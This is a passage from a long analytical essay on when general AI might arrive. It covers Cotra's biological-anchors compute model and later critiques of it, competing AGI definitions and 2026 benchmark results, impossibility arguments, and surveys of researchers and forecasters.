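Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning a model that, if people ran many copies of it, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A machine that matched people in most cognitive work would probably qualify. She used six biological quantities, which she called anchors, to estimate how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms.

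Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, which gave 10^27 FLOP. She did this because AI systems already needed far more experience than people do, and because babies may start with some knowledge from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on about 100 lifetimes of reading, and DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of the video game StarCraft. AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP at a cost of around $1 million, and companies would gladly have spent much more for a transformative model. Since none had appeared, Cotra also ruled out totals below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of totals up to 10^27. The median rose to 10^28 FLOP, or 10,000 times the original lifetime figure.

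Three of the other anchors start from the size of a neural network. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about 10^16 FLOP for each "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much data as a person does in one second. That is ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for less efficient design. Judging by the networks of 2020, such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Her formula for the total is:

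training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the FLOP per subjective second. D is the number of training examples, which she expected to grow roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. H is the "effective horizon", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word in a text, but it might be years for running a company.

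Cotra's short horizon has a median of 32 seconds, the medium horizon nearly nine hours, and the long horizon about a year. Her median estimate of training compute for the short horizon is 10^31 FLOP, which implies about 30 trillion examples.

The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. Suppose that a fraction q of the examples teach one-second tasks, the same fraction of the rest teach ten-second tasks, and so on up to tasks of 32 years. The average horizon is about 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, so training takes about 150,000 times more compute in the second case.

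The genome anchor keeps the same F but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. The smaller model needs far fewer examples, but Cotra assumed each example would take years of experience. She doubted researchers could quickly design such a compact network. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations at every step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks.

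The evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor was like a nematode worm, with a nervous system that performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Grok 4's training used about as much compute as 50 seconds of this. The figure leaves out the animals' surroundings, which a real rerun of evolution would have to simulate. But researchers could search much more efficiently than evolution did, because populations were as large as the food supply allowed and an animal's survival depended heavily on luck.

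| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, after her adjustments | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

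### From FLOP to dates

Cotra turned these totals into dates by forecasting how much compute a developer could buy and how far better algorithms would reduce the requirement. A 2022 guide by Epoch AI sets out her assumptions. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor. The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1 per cent of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

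The model gave a probability of about 8 per cent that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI to 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050, with a new median of about 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and seen AI improve faster than she expected.

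### Algorithmic progress

Cotra said that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks from different years until each matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The best design of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, equivalent to about a 1.3-fold reduction in compute a year, partly because researchers can't measure their progress towards a system that nobody has built.

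That was probably her most damaging mistake, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten. It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared her inputs with Epoch AI's data for the years since. Her forecasts of spending and computing prices were close, but algorithms had improved about 3-fold a year. Together with the growth in compute, that made the leading training run 10.7 times more effective each year, compared with the 3.6 times she had expected. The retrospective attributes the faster progress to the choice of task. AlexNet's task was easy and researchers had already made most of the improvements on it, whereas the hardest problems in AI still had plenty of room for better methods.

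GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, so the medium-horizon anchor was 10^11 times larger. The time to close that gap is:

years = 11 ÷ log10(growth per year)

Growth of 3.6 times a year takes about 20 years, which gives 2040, and growth of 10.7 times takes about 11, which gives 2031. (Cotra's own date was later than 2040 because she expected her trends to level off.)

The choice of anchor affects the model's dates much less than the other inputs do. The retrospective found that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the dates, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, answered questions about computing prices, spending and algorithms. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* found that their answers move Cotra's median from 2050 to about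 2090 with her anchors unchanged. Tom Davidson got 2043 from his 2023 version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research. Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into that version and got 2030.

Published estimates of algorithmic progress now range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table converts the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 into the amount needed to get the same result with 2020 algorithms, assuming five years of progress at each estimated rate.

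| Progress per year | Over five years | Grok 4 in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Cotra's anchors it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 4-fold | 2 × 10^27 | None |
| 3-fold | 240-fold | 10^29 | Lifetime |
| 10-fold | 100,000-fold | 5 × 10^31 | Lifetime, short horizon |
| 60-fold | 780 million-fold | 4 × 10^35 | All except long horizon and evolution |

The medium-horizon anchor is 3,000 times higher than the short-horizon one. But after five years, 3-fold and 60-fold annual progress differ by a factor of 3.2 million, and the gap keeps growing. A forecaster who is unsure about the rate of progress therefore gains little by choosing an anchor carefully.

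The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. A small new model can often match a large old one with little compute by learning from the old one's answers, but that doesn't reduce the compute needed to reach a capability for the first time. The 60-fold rate would also have taken Grok 4 past the anchor that Cotra thought most likely, yet nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed. Either her anchors are too low or progress that fast doesn't carry over to the hardest tasks. A rate nearer 3-fold fits what has happened better, though this assumes the anchors are roughly right.

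Some readers had noticed the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on a few guesses, and noted that her forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values where it should have used ranges.

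### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought better inputs wouldn't fix the method, because brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He also expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation obsolete. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, but many people could by 1920, and a forecast of how much engine power an inventor could afford would have missed most of what changed.

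The history of AI gives his first point some support. By Cotra's estimate, the AI systems of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. Unlike a mouse, GPT-3 could write fluent English but couldn't find its way across a field. It is hard to say what it would mean for such a system to be as capable as an insect.

Cotra's defenders reply that her estimate is an upper limit on how long general AI might take, and doesn't assume that the AI will resemble a brain. Training one enormous network is an unusually wasteful way to make an intelligent machine, so if that would work by 2050, a more efficient method could only bring the date forward. Epoch AI calls the result a "soft upper bound" in its guide. The reply is fair, but the bound is loose, since the anchors span 13 orders of magnitude. The bound also assumes that a large enough network would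 work at all, which Cotra thought about 90 per cent likely for one trained with as much compute as evolution used.

The retrospective concludes that Cotra and Yudkowsky were each partly right. It finds that no new paradigm had appeared by 2026 and that progress was smooth enough to measure in FLOP, as Cotra had assumed. But Yudkowsky had expected general AI sooner than she did. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the same blog, says that he once gave even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He had reasoned that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find a faster approach before then. So far, current methods have improved quickly enough that researchers haven't needed one.

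This verdict is provisional. The retrospective calls Cotra's date wrong because most forecasters now expect general AI earlier, and they could be wrong too.

### Why 500 lifetimes might not be enough

If AI systems learned as much from each operation as brains do, a training run with 500 times the computation a brain does in a lifetime should be more than enough for general AI. People explain why it hasn't been in several ways, which imply quite different amounts of additional compute.

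One explanation is that the lifetime figure is too low. The brain may do more than 10^15 FLOP/s, or evolution may have done much of the training before birth. In the comments on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, one reader compared a newborn's brain to a network that has already had some training. Another answered that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. The arithmetic supports this, since 7.5 × 10^8 bytes is 6 × 10^9 bits, or one bit for every 17,000 synapses if the brain has 10^14. But a good recipe for learning might fit in a few megabytes and still have taken evolution an enormous search to find, just as a short password can take years to guess. If researchers build a network that starts with random connections and learns as quickly as a child, evolution's head start can't matter much. Better evidence about how much detail a neuron model needs would narrow the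 range for the brain's speed.

Current algorithms may also learn less from each example. By Cotra's count, GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 100 lifetimes of reading, or 10^11 seconds. Its training took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3 × 10^12 per second of reading, some 300 times less than a brain would perform at 10^15 FLOP/s. Larger networks generally learn more from the same data, so part of the gap in learning per example may be due to network size rather than the algorithms.

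Counting words may be unfair to AI, though, because children also see, hear and touch things. Another comment on Cotra's update estimates a person's sensory input at a million bits a second, or 10^15 bits over 10^9 seconds. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), at no more than 20 bits each, come to 6 × 10^12 bits, less than a hundredth of that. Much sensory input is repetitive, however, and the case of Helen Keller suggests that people can manage without most of it. A direct test would be to train networks of different sizes on only the words a child hears and reads, with and without video, and see which catch up with the child. If none did, however large, the learning method would be at fault, and adding compute would be a poor substitute for improving the method.

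The history of AI suggests that compute has been an important constraint. According to Epoch AI's guide, several of the algorithms behind modern AI were decades old before researchers had enough compute to make them competitive, and the retrospective attributes most of the improvement since 2020 to compute. But if algorithms have improved 3-fold a year while the compute for leading runs grew 3.6-fold, ideas have contributed almost as much as hardware. The main constraint on general AI might still be a missing idea rather than compute, which would make the 500 lifetimes irrelevant. Developers could test this by training the same design with 100 times more compute. If the larger model still failed at the same kinds of task, something other than compute would be missing.

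The last possibility is that 500 lifetimes are nearly enough, and that human-level ability is close or already here. At 3-fold algorithmic progress, Grok 4 was about 80 times short of Cotra's short-horizon anchor. Growth of 10.7 times a year would close that gap in under two years, by about mid-2027, and would reach the medium-horizon anchor in about 2030.

Which of those anchors applies depends on whether skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. The retrospective rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being general AI. This seems to confuse Cotra's horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model trains on, with the horizon in the METR results it cites, which is the length of the tasks a trained model can complete. When a model trained mostly to predict the next word completes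 a task that takes a person several hours, its skills have carried over, which is evidence for the short-horizon anchor. If such models go on to complete projects that take people months, general AI needs much less compute than most of Cotra's anchors imply. If they stall at tasks that take people a few days, however much compute developers add, the longer horizons are probably closer to correct.

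## Why many researchers call general AI theoretical, and the replies

Many researchers call general AI theoretical, and nobody knows whether more compute will let AI models do tasks that take people longer than a few days. Some of these researchers mean only that no existing system qualifies. Others mean that no known method will produce one, or that building one is infeasible. People often confuse these claims, although a single new model could refute the first, while a sound proof of infeasibility would apply to every future model. None of the claims depends on copying a brain, so they have to be judged separately from whether emulation is possible.

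### Definitions that give different verdicts

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, later helped write a scale for it. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system on its range of tasks and on how well it does them compared with people who have the relevant skill. For example, the scale compares a system's English writing only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English.

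| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | General systems in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | None |

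On this scale, a weak form of general AI already existed in 2023. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches most older definitions, including Legg's. OpenAI's charter requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is closer to the Exceptional level. So two people could agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is general AI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig called the language models of mid-2023 AGI because they could handle so many kinds of tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that a system that can do mathematics but often gets it wrong isn't performing well enough.

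The scale doesn't require physical skill, but it requires a system to learn new tasks and to ask a person for help when needed. How the system works doesn't affect its rating. Morris and colleagues point out that transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, succeeded without learning as humans do, which suggests that general AI doesn't need brain-like processes.

The scale is hard to apply because it needs a standard set of tasks, and nobody has agreed on one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the scale, describes existing tests as still missing parts of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with people.

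*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does supply a list of tasks. It defines general AI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on which mental abilities tend to go together. It has ten areas, each worth ten points, and a system needs all 100 to count as general AI.

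| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 for everything else. It scored zero for storing long-term memories, which includes remembering the gist of a story and continuing to apply a user's correction without a reminder. Even a very knowledgeable new employee would be hard to keep on if she couldn't remember such things.

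*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that, although the underlying theory is well tested, the scoring is discretionary, including the weight of each area, the treatment of memory and the rule for combining the scores. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, both models would have scored zero. If they had left out the storage of memories, GPT-5 would have scored 63 per cent. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025, so its score is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

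### Test results from 2026

A striking recent result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games with no instructions. Players must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize therefore counts a player's actions as well as the levels completed, because the number of actions shows how much experience the player needed. It set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all the games.

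In May 2026, the best models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Four months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness (the software that connects the model to the game).

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so 62.7 per cent is the figure to use for comparing them. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

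| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's features, even at the lowest setting, but never more than 62.7 per cent without them. This suggests that its main difficulty with the Standard harness is keeping track of what it has already worked out, rather than reasoning. It is arguably unfair to test a model without its memory when the people who took the test kept theirs. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

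Astra also learned the games efficiently. With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI.

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's results table for November 2026 lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. These scores probably come from the Provider Adapter harness, because the table lists GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent. Some other recent models still do very badly. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series, but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. If near-perfect scores on one test of unfamiliar puzzles are such a poor guide to scores on the next, they are weak evidence of general ability.

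ARC Prize says it is "not claiming" that Astra is AGI, and it warned when the test launched that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Reliability is one of the remaining gaps. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's launch post gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, which the company changed to 2 per cent and then back again. If this means that 4.2 per cent of answers contain something false, and the errors are independent, work that relied on 16 answers would include at least one false answer about half the time (0.958^16 ≈ 0.5), so someone would have to check it.

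It is also unclear how well these models learn anything that lasts. Astra's context management helps it keep track of earlier events in a game, which is different from getting better at a job over several months.

Physical skill matters only under some definitions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, defines AGI as any intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. Morris and colleagues list the five tests he proposed in 2022:

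- understand a film
- understand a novel
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form.

The cooking test requires a robot. Marcus also co-authored the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves out physical skills because it is meant to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". A system could therefore meet one definition he has supported and fail the other.

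### The argument that general AI already exists

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in Nature that current language models have general intelligence. They used a common definition of general AI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They said that people who deny that AI meets this definition hold machines to a higher standard than they hold humans. Nobody knows everything or can do every task, and we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.

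Chen and his co-authors used three tiers of evidence, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real people. The next tier is expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and his co-authors think the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to demand the third.

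They also answer several objections. Models make things up, but people have false memories too. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a level plays as well as one who reached it in a year. Models have no bodies, but we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. Models don't set their own goals, but neither would an oracle that answered every question correctly and otherwise stayed silent, and we would still call it intelligent.

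Philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour can't be enough, because a large enough look-up table could give the right reply to anything a person typed, and nobody would call the table intelligent. We infer intelligence from other people's behaviour partly because we know they have brains like ours. AI systems came about very differently, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in them.

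The table would have to be enormous. A keyboard with 30 keys can produce about 10^739 different messages of 500 characters, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build the table and says his point is conceptual. But his example, like Searle's Chinese room, gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at a job.

Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues seem to shift their definition of general intelligence. They define it by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. They could answer, following Morris and colleagues, that moving about isn't a cognitive task. Their example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, doesn't help them much, because he had a body and had grown up using it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about their comment, objects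 that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters because a system could have broad, flexible intelligence without matching people at most tasks.

Other objections relate more directly to work. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence requires forming new goals in response to new situations and adapting while pursuing them, and he thought the oracle example didn't answer this. Another reader observed that a professor can usually state the limits of her knowledge, whereas a language model's errors are hard to predict.

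Chen and his co-authors make a good case that current models have great breadth and that critics often demand perfection. Their case is weaker if general AI means AI that can replace people in their jobs, as it did for Gubrud. The chess example compares two players who have both finished learning, but an employer usually needs someone who can learn a new role from a few weeks of experience, so the speed of learning matters a great deal. One can still reasonably say that no existing system qualifies, but this increasingly depends on requiring reliability, lasting learning or physical skill, which not everyone does.

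### Whether language models can get there

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects machines to match people eventually but thinks language models are the wrong route. He argues that text contains little of what children and animals learn by watching the world and acting in it. In his view, a system trained to predict the next word therefore lacks a good model of the physical world to test its plans against.

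LeCun has also argued that errors build up as a language model writes. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer outside the range of correct ones, and the model can never recover, the probability that an answer of n words stays correct is

P = (1 − e)^n

If each word independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the probability that a text contains no errors is about 37 per cent after 1,000 words and less than 1 per cent after 5,000.

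The best reply to the point about world models comes from ARC-AGI-3, which requires a player to explore an unfamiliar world, build a predictive model of it and plan with that model. ARC Prize reports that Astra invented a compact notation for tracking objects and rules. In a separate set-up that let it write and run code, it built software for each game. For one maze game, it wrote a route-finding program, then added the rules of combat and the movements of patrolling enemies. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

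The formula is correct only if errors are independent and permanent. That last program suggests they needn't be permanent, because a system that checks its predictions against the world can notice a mistake and go back, so one wrong word needn't ruin everything after it.

LeCun could fairly answer that a small game with fixed rules is much easier to model than a kitchen, where food burns and pans slip. The success also didn't come from text prediction alone, because developers train such systems further by trial and error and surround them with software that stores notes and runs code. LeCun may therefore be right that predicting text isn't enough, and developers may still reach general AI by adding to a model that began as a text predictor. Marcus's cooking test would test LeCun's view better than any game on a screen, because a robot has to deal with objects that nobody has described to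 it in advance.

### The argument from complex systems

A few researchers think no method will produce general AI. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that it is mathematically impossible because human intelligence arises from complex systems whose behaviour no model of any kind can capture. They also say that intelligence must cope with open-ended, non-ergodic environments. Non-ergodic roughly means that even a very long record of the past isn't a reliable sample of what may happen next. A model trained on such a record could fail badly when something new occurs.

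But people can't predict these environments exactly either. A shopkeeper manages without a mathematical model of her customers, and a machine would need only to cope as well as she does. To rule out such a machine, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that brains cope in a way no computable process could match. The same reply applies to the earlier worry about chaos in the brain.

Landgrebe and Smith also distrust rising test scores. They blame contamination (test questions or answers leaking into the training data), badly made tests, and developers who optimise for the test. These problems are real and justify discounting some scores, but a bad test can't show that the ability it was meant to measure is absent, let alone impossible.

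### The proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most precise claim that general AI is infeasible, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that some program could behave like a person. But they claim to prove that finding that program by machine learning would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

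They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has samples of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, both written as strings of bits. The samples come from a distribution D, which captures how people may behave in different situations. For each s, a set B_s of behaviours counts as human-like, out of a larger set B of all possible behaviours. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

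Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the length of a situation in bits, |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the small margin by which the program must beat guessing. The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For example, if there are 16 possible behaviours and people would show 4 of them, guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If n is 1,000 and the margin is 1/n, the program has to succeed 25.1 per cent of the time.

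This is a very low standard, and van Rooij and colleagues make Dr Ingenia's task easier in other ways too. The data contain no errors or bias. Dr Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and needs only a small probability of success. A suitable program is guaranteed to exist, and it may even be quick to run. They argue that the real problem must be harder than this idealised one.

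The proof links the task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives sample inputs, each with an answer of 0 or 1, and is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts every answer correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution.

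The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some learning method could solve Dr Ingenia's problem in a reasonable time.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were samples of human behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program does noticeably better than a coin, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there almost certainly isn't one.
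5. The learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance in a reasonable time, which is impossible if the standard belief about NP-hard problems is right.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look. They also argue that building one ability at a time won't help, because anyone who could build the parts and join them would have solved the whole problem.

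### Whether the proof is about people

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof never uses any fact about people. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal description, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The proof shows that no method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew. It doesn't show that human behaviour is hard to learn.

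The proof must be flawed, because it would also show that computers can't learn to sort the photographs in the well-known ImageNet collection, which they have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell pictures that are darker than average grey from lighter ones.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and her sentences mostly follow a grammar. Guerzhoy compares this with SAT, a standard problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. SAT is NP-hard in general but easy when each condition involves at most two variables, so the general result doesn't show that a particular SAT puzzle is hard.

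Learning systems also have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others. The first networks to do well on ImageNet had a design that suited natural images. Children presumably have such biases too, since they learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples.

Van Rooij and colleagues might reply that human behaviour is close to arbitrary, because a person with a pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm. For instance, no learner could predict the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret key. Guerzhoy accepts that such cases exist but doubts that they matter, because nobody thinks a machine has to guess secret keys to be intelligent. People also have limited working memory, and the algorithms they follow may mostly be ones already written down. To repair the proof, its defenders would have to define human-like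 behaviour mathematically and show that an important part of it is hard to learn.

Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. He doesn't claim to have shown the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that general AI is inevitable.

Even a repaired proof might not apply to general AI as most people define it. Dr Ingenia has to reproduce human behaviour, while most definitions require a machine to perform tasks as well as people do. When Astra finishes a level in half the usual number of moves, it isn't behaving like a typical person, but nobody would call that a failure.

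The proof concerns how quickly the work of finding a program grows as situations get more complicated, not the size of present computers. If the work doubled with every extra bit needed to describe a situation, a 100-bit situation would take about 10^30 steps, or 40,000 years on a machine that does 10^18 steps a second. A machine a thousand times faster would handle only ten more bits in the same time, and even a short written sentence takes several hundred. If van Rooij and colleagues were right, no supercomputer would ever be big enough to learn human-like behaviour from examples. But their proof sets no minimum on the compute for the finished program, which might run on an ordinary computer.

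## What surveys and forecasts say about dates

Few AI researchers share van Rooij and colleagues' view that general AI is infeasible. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, and only 3.9 per cent said nobody can build it. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 per cent thought general AI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 19.4 per cent in three to five years. The poll defined general AI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

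The same people were less confident about how to build general AI. While 52.4 per cent said it needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough and 26.2 per cent thought they might be. At least 19 of the 103 must therefore believe both that general AI is here or at most five years away and that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Some may expect the breakthrough soon, but others may not have compared their two answers. With only 103 replies, the 52.4 per cent figure could be off by ten percentage points in either direction, even if the people who replied are typical.

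### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run a much larger survey four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers it collected in December 2024. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and received 1,580 usable responses. The main question is when there will be a 50 per cent chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another version is when machines will be able to take over every occupation.

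The previous round had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that their forecasts assume science continues without disruption, which leaves out wars and deliberate halts to research.

| Survey round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

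The 2016 survey gave 2061 as the date for every task, so the estimate hardly changed over six years and then moved 17 years earlier over the next two.

The occupation date in each row should be no later than the task date, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. AI Impacts' researchers say it isn't clear why the occupation dates are so much later, though differences in wording and definition may contribute. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons and judges, and of reasons why those jobs would be hard to automate. A journalist could use the same survey to report either that researchers expect human-level machines in 2042 or that they don't expect them until 2098.

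Only about 10 per cent of the people invited replied. AI Impacts' researchers think the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues the survey drew from. Those people see new models first, but they also have a financial interest in their employers' success, so it is hard to say whether including more of them would make the dates more accurate.

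### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a commercial system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. It also can't cost more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

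The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert probability of 80 per cent. If it happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters gave the same probability and a median date of 2047.

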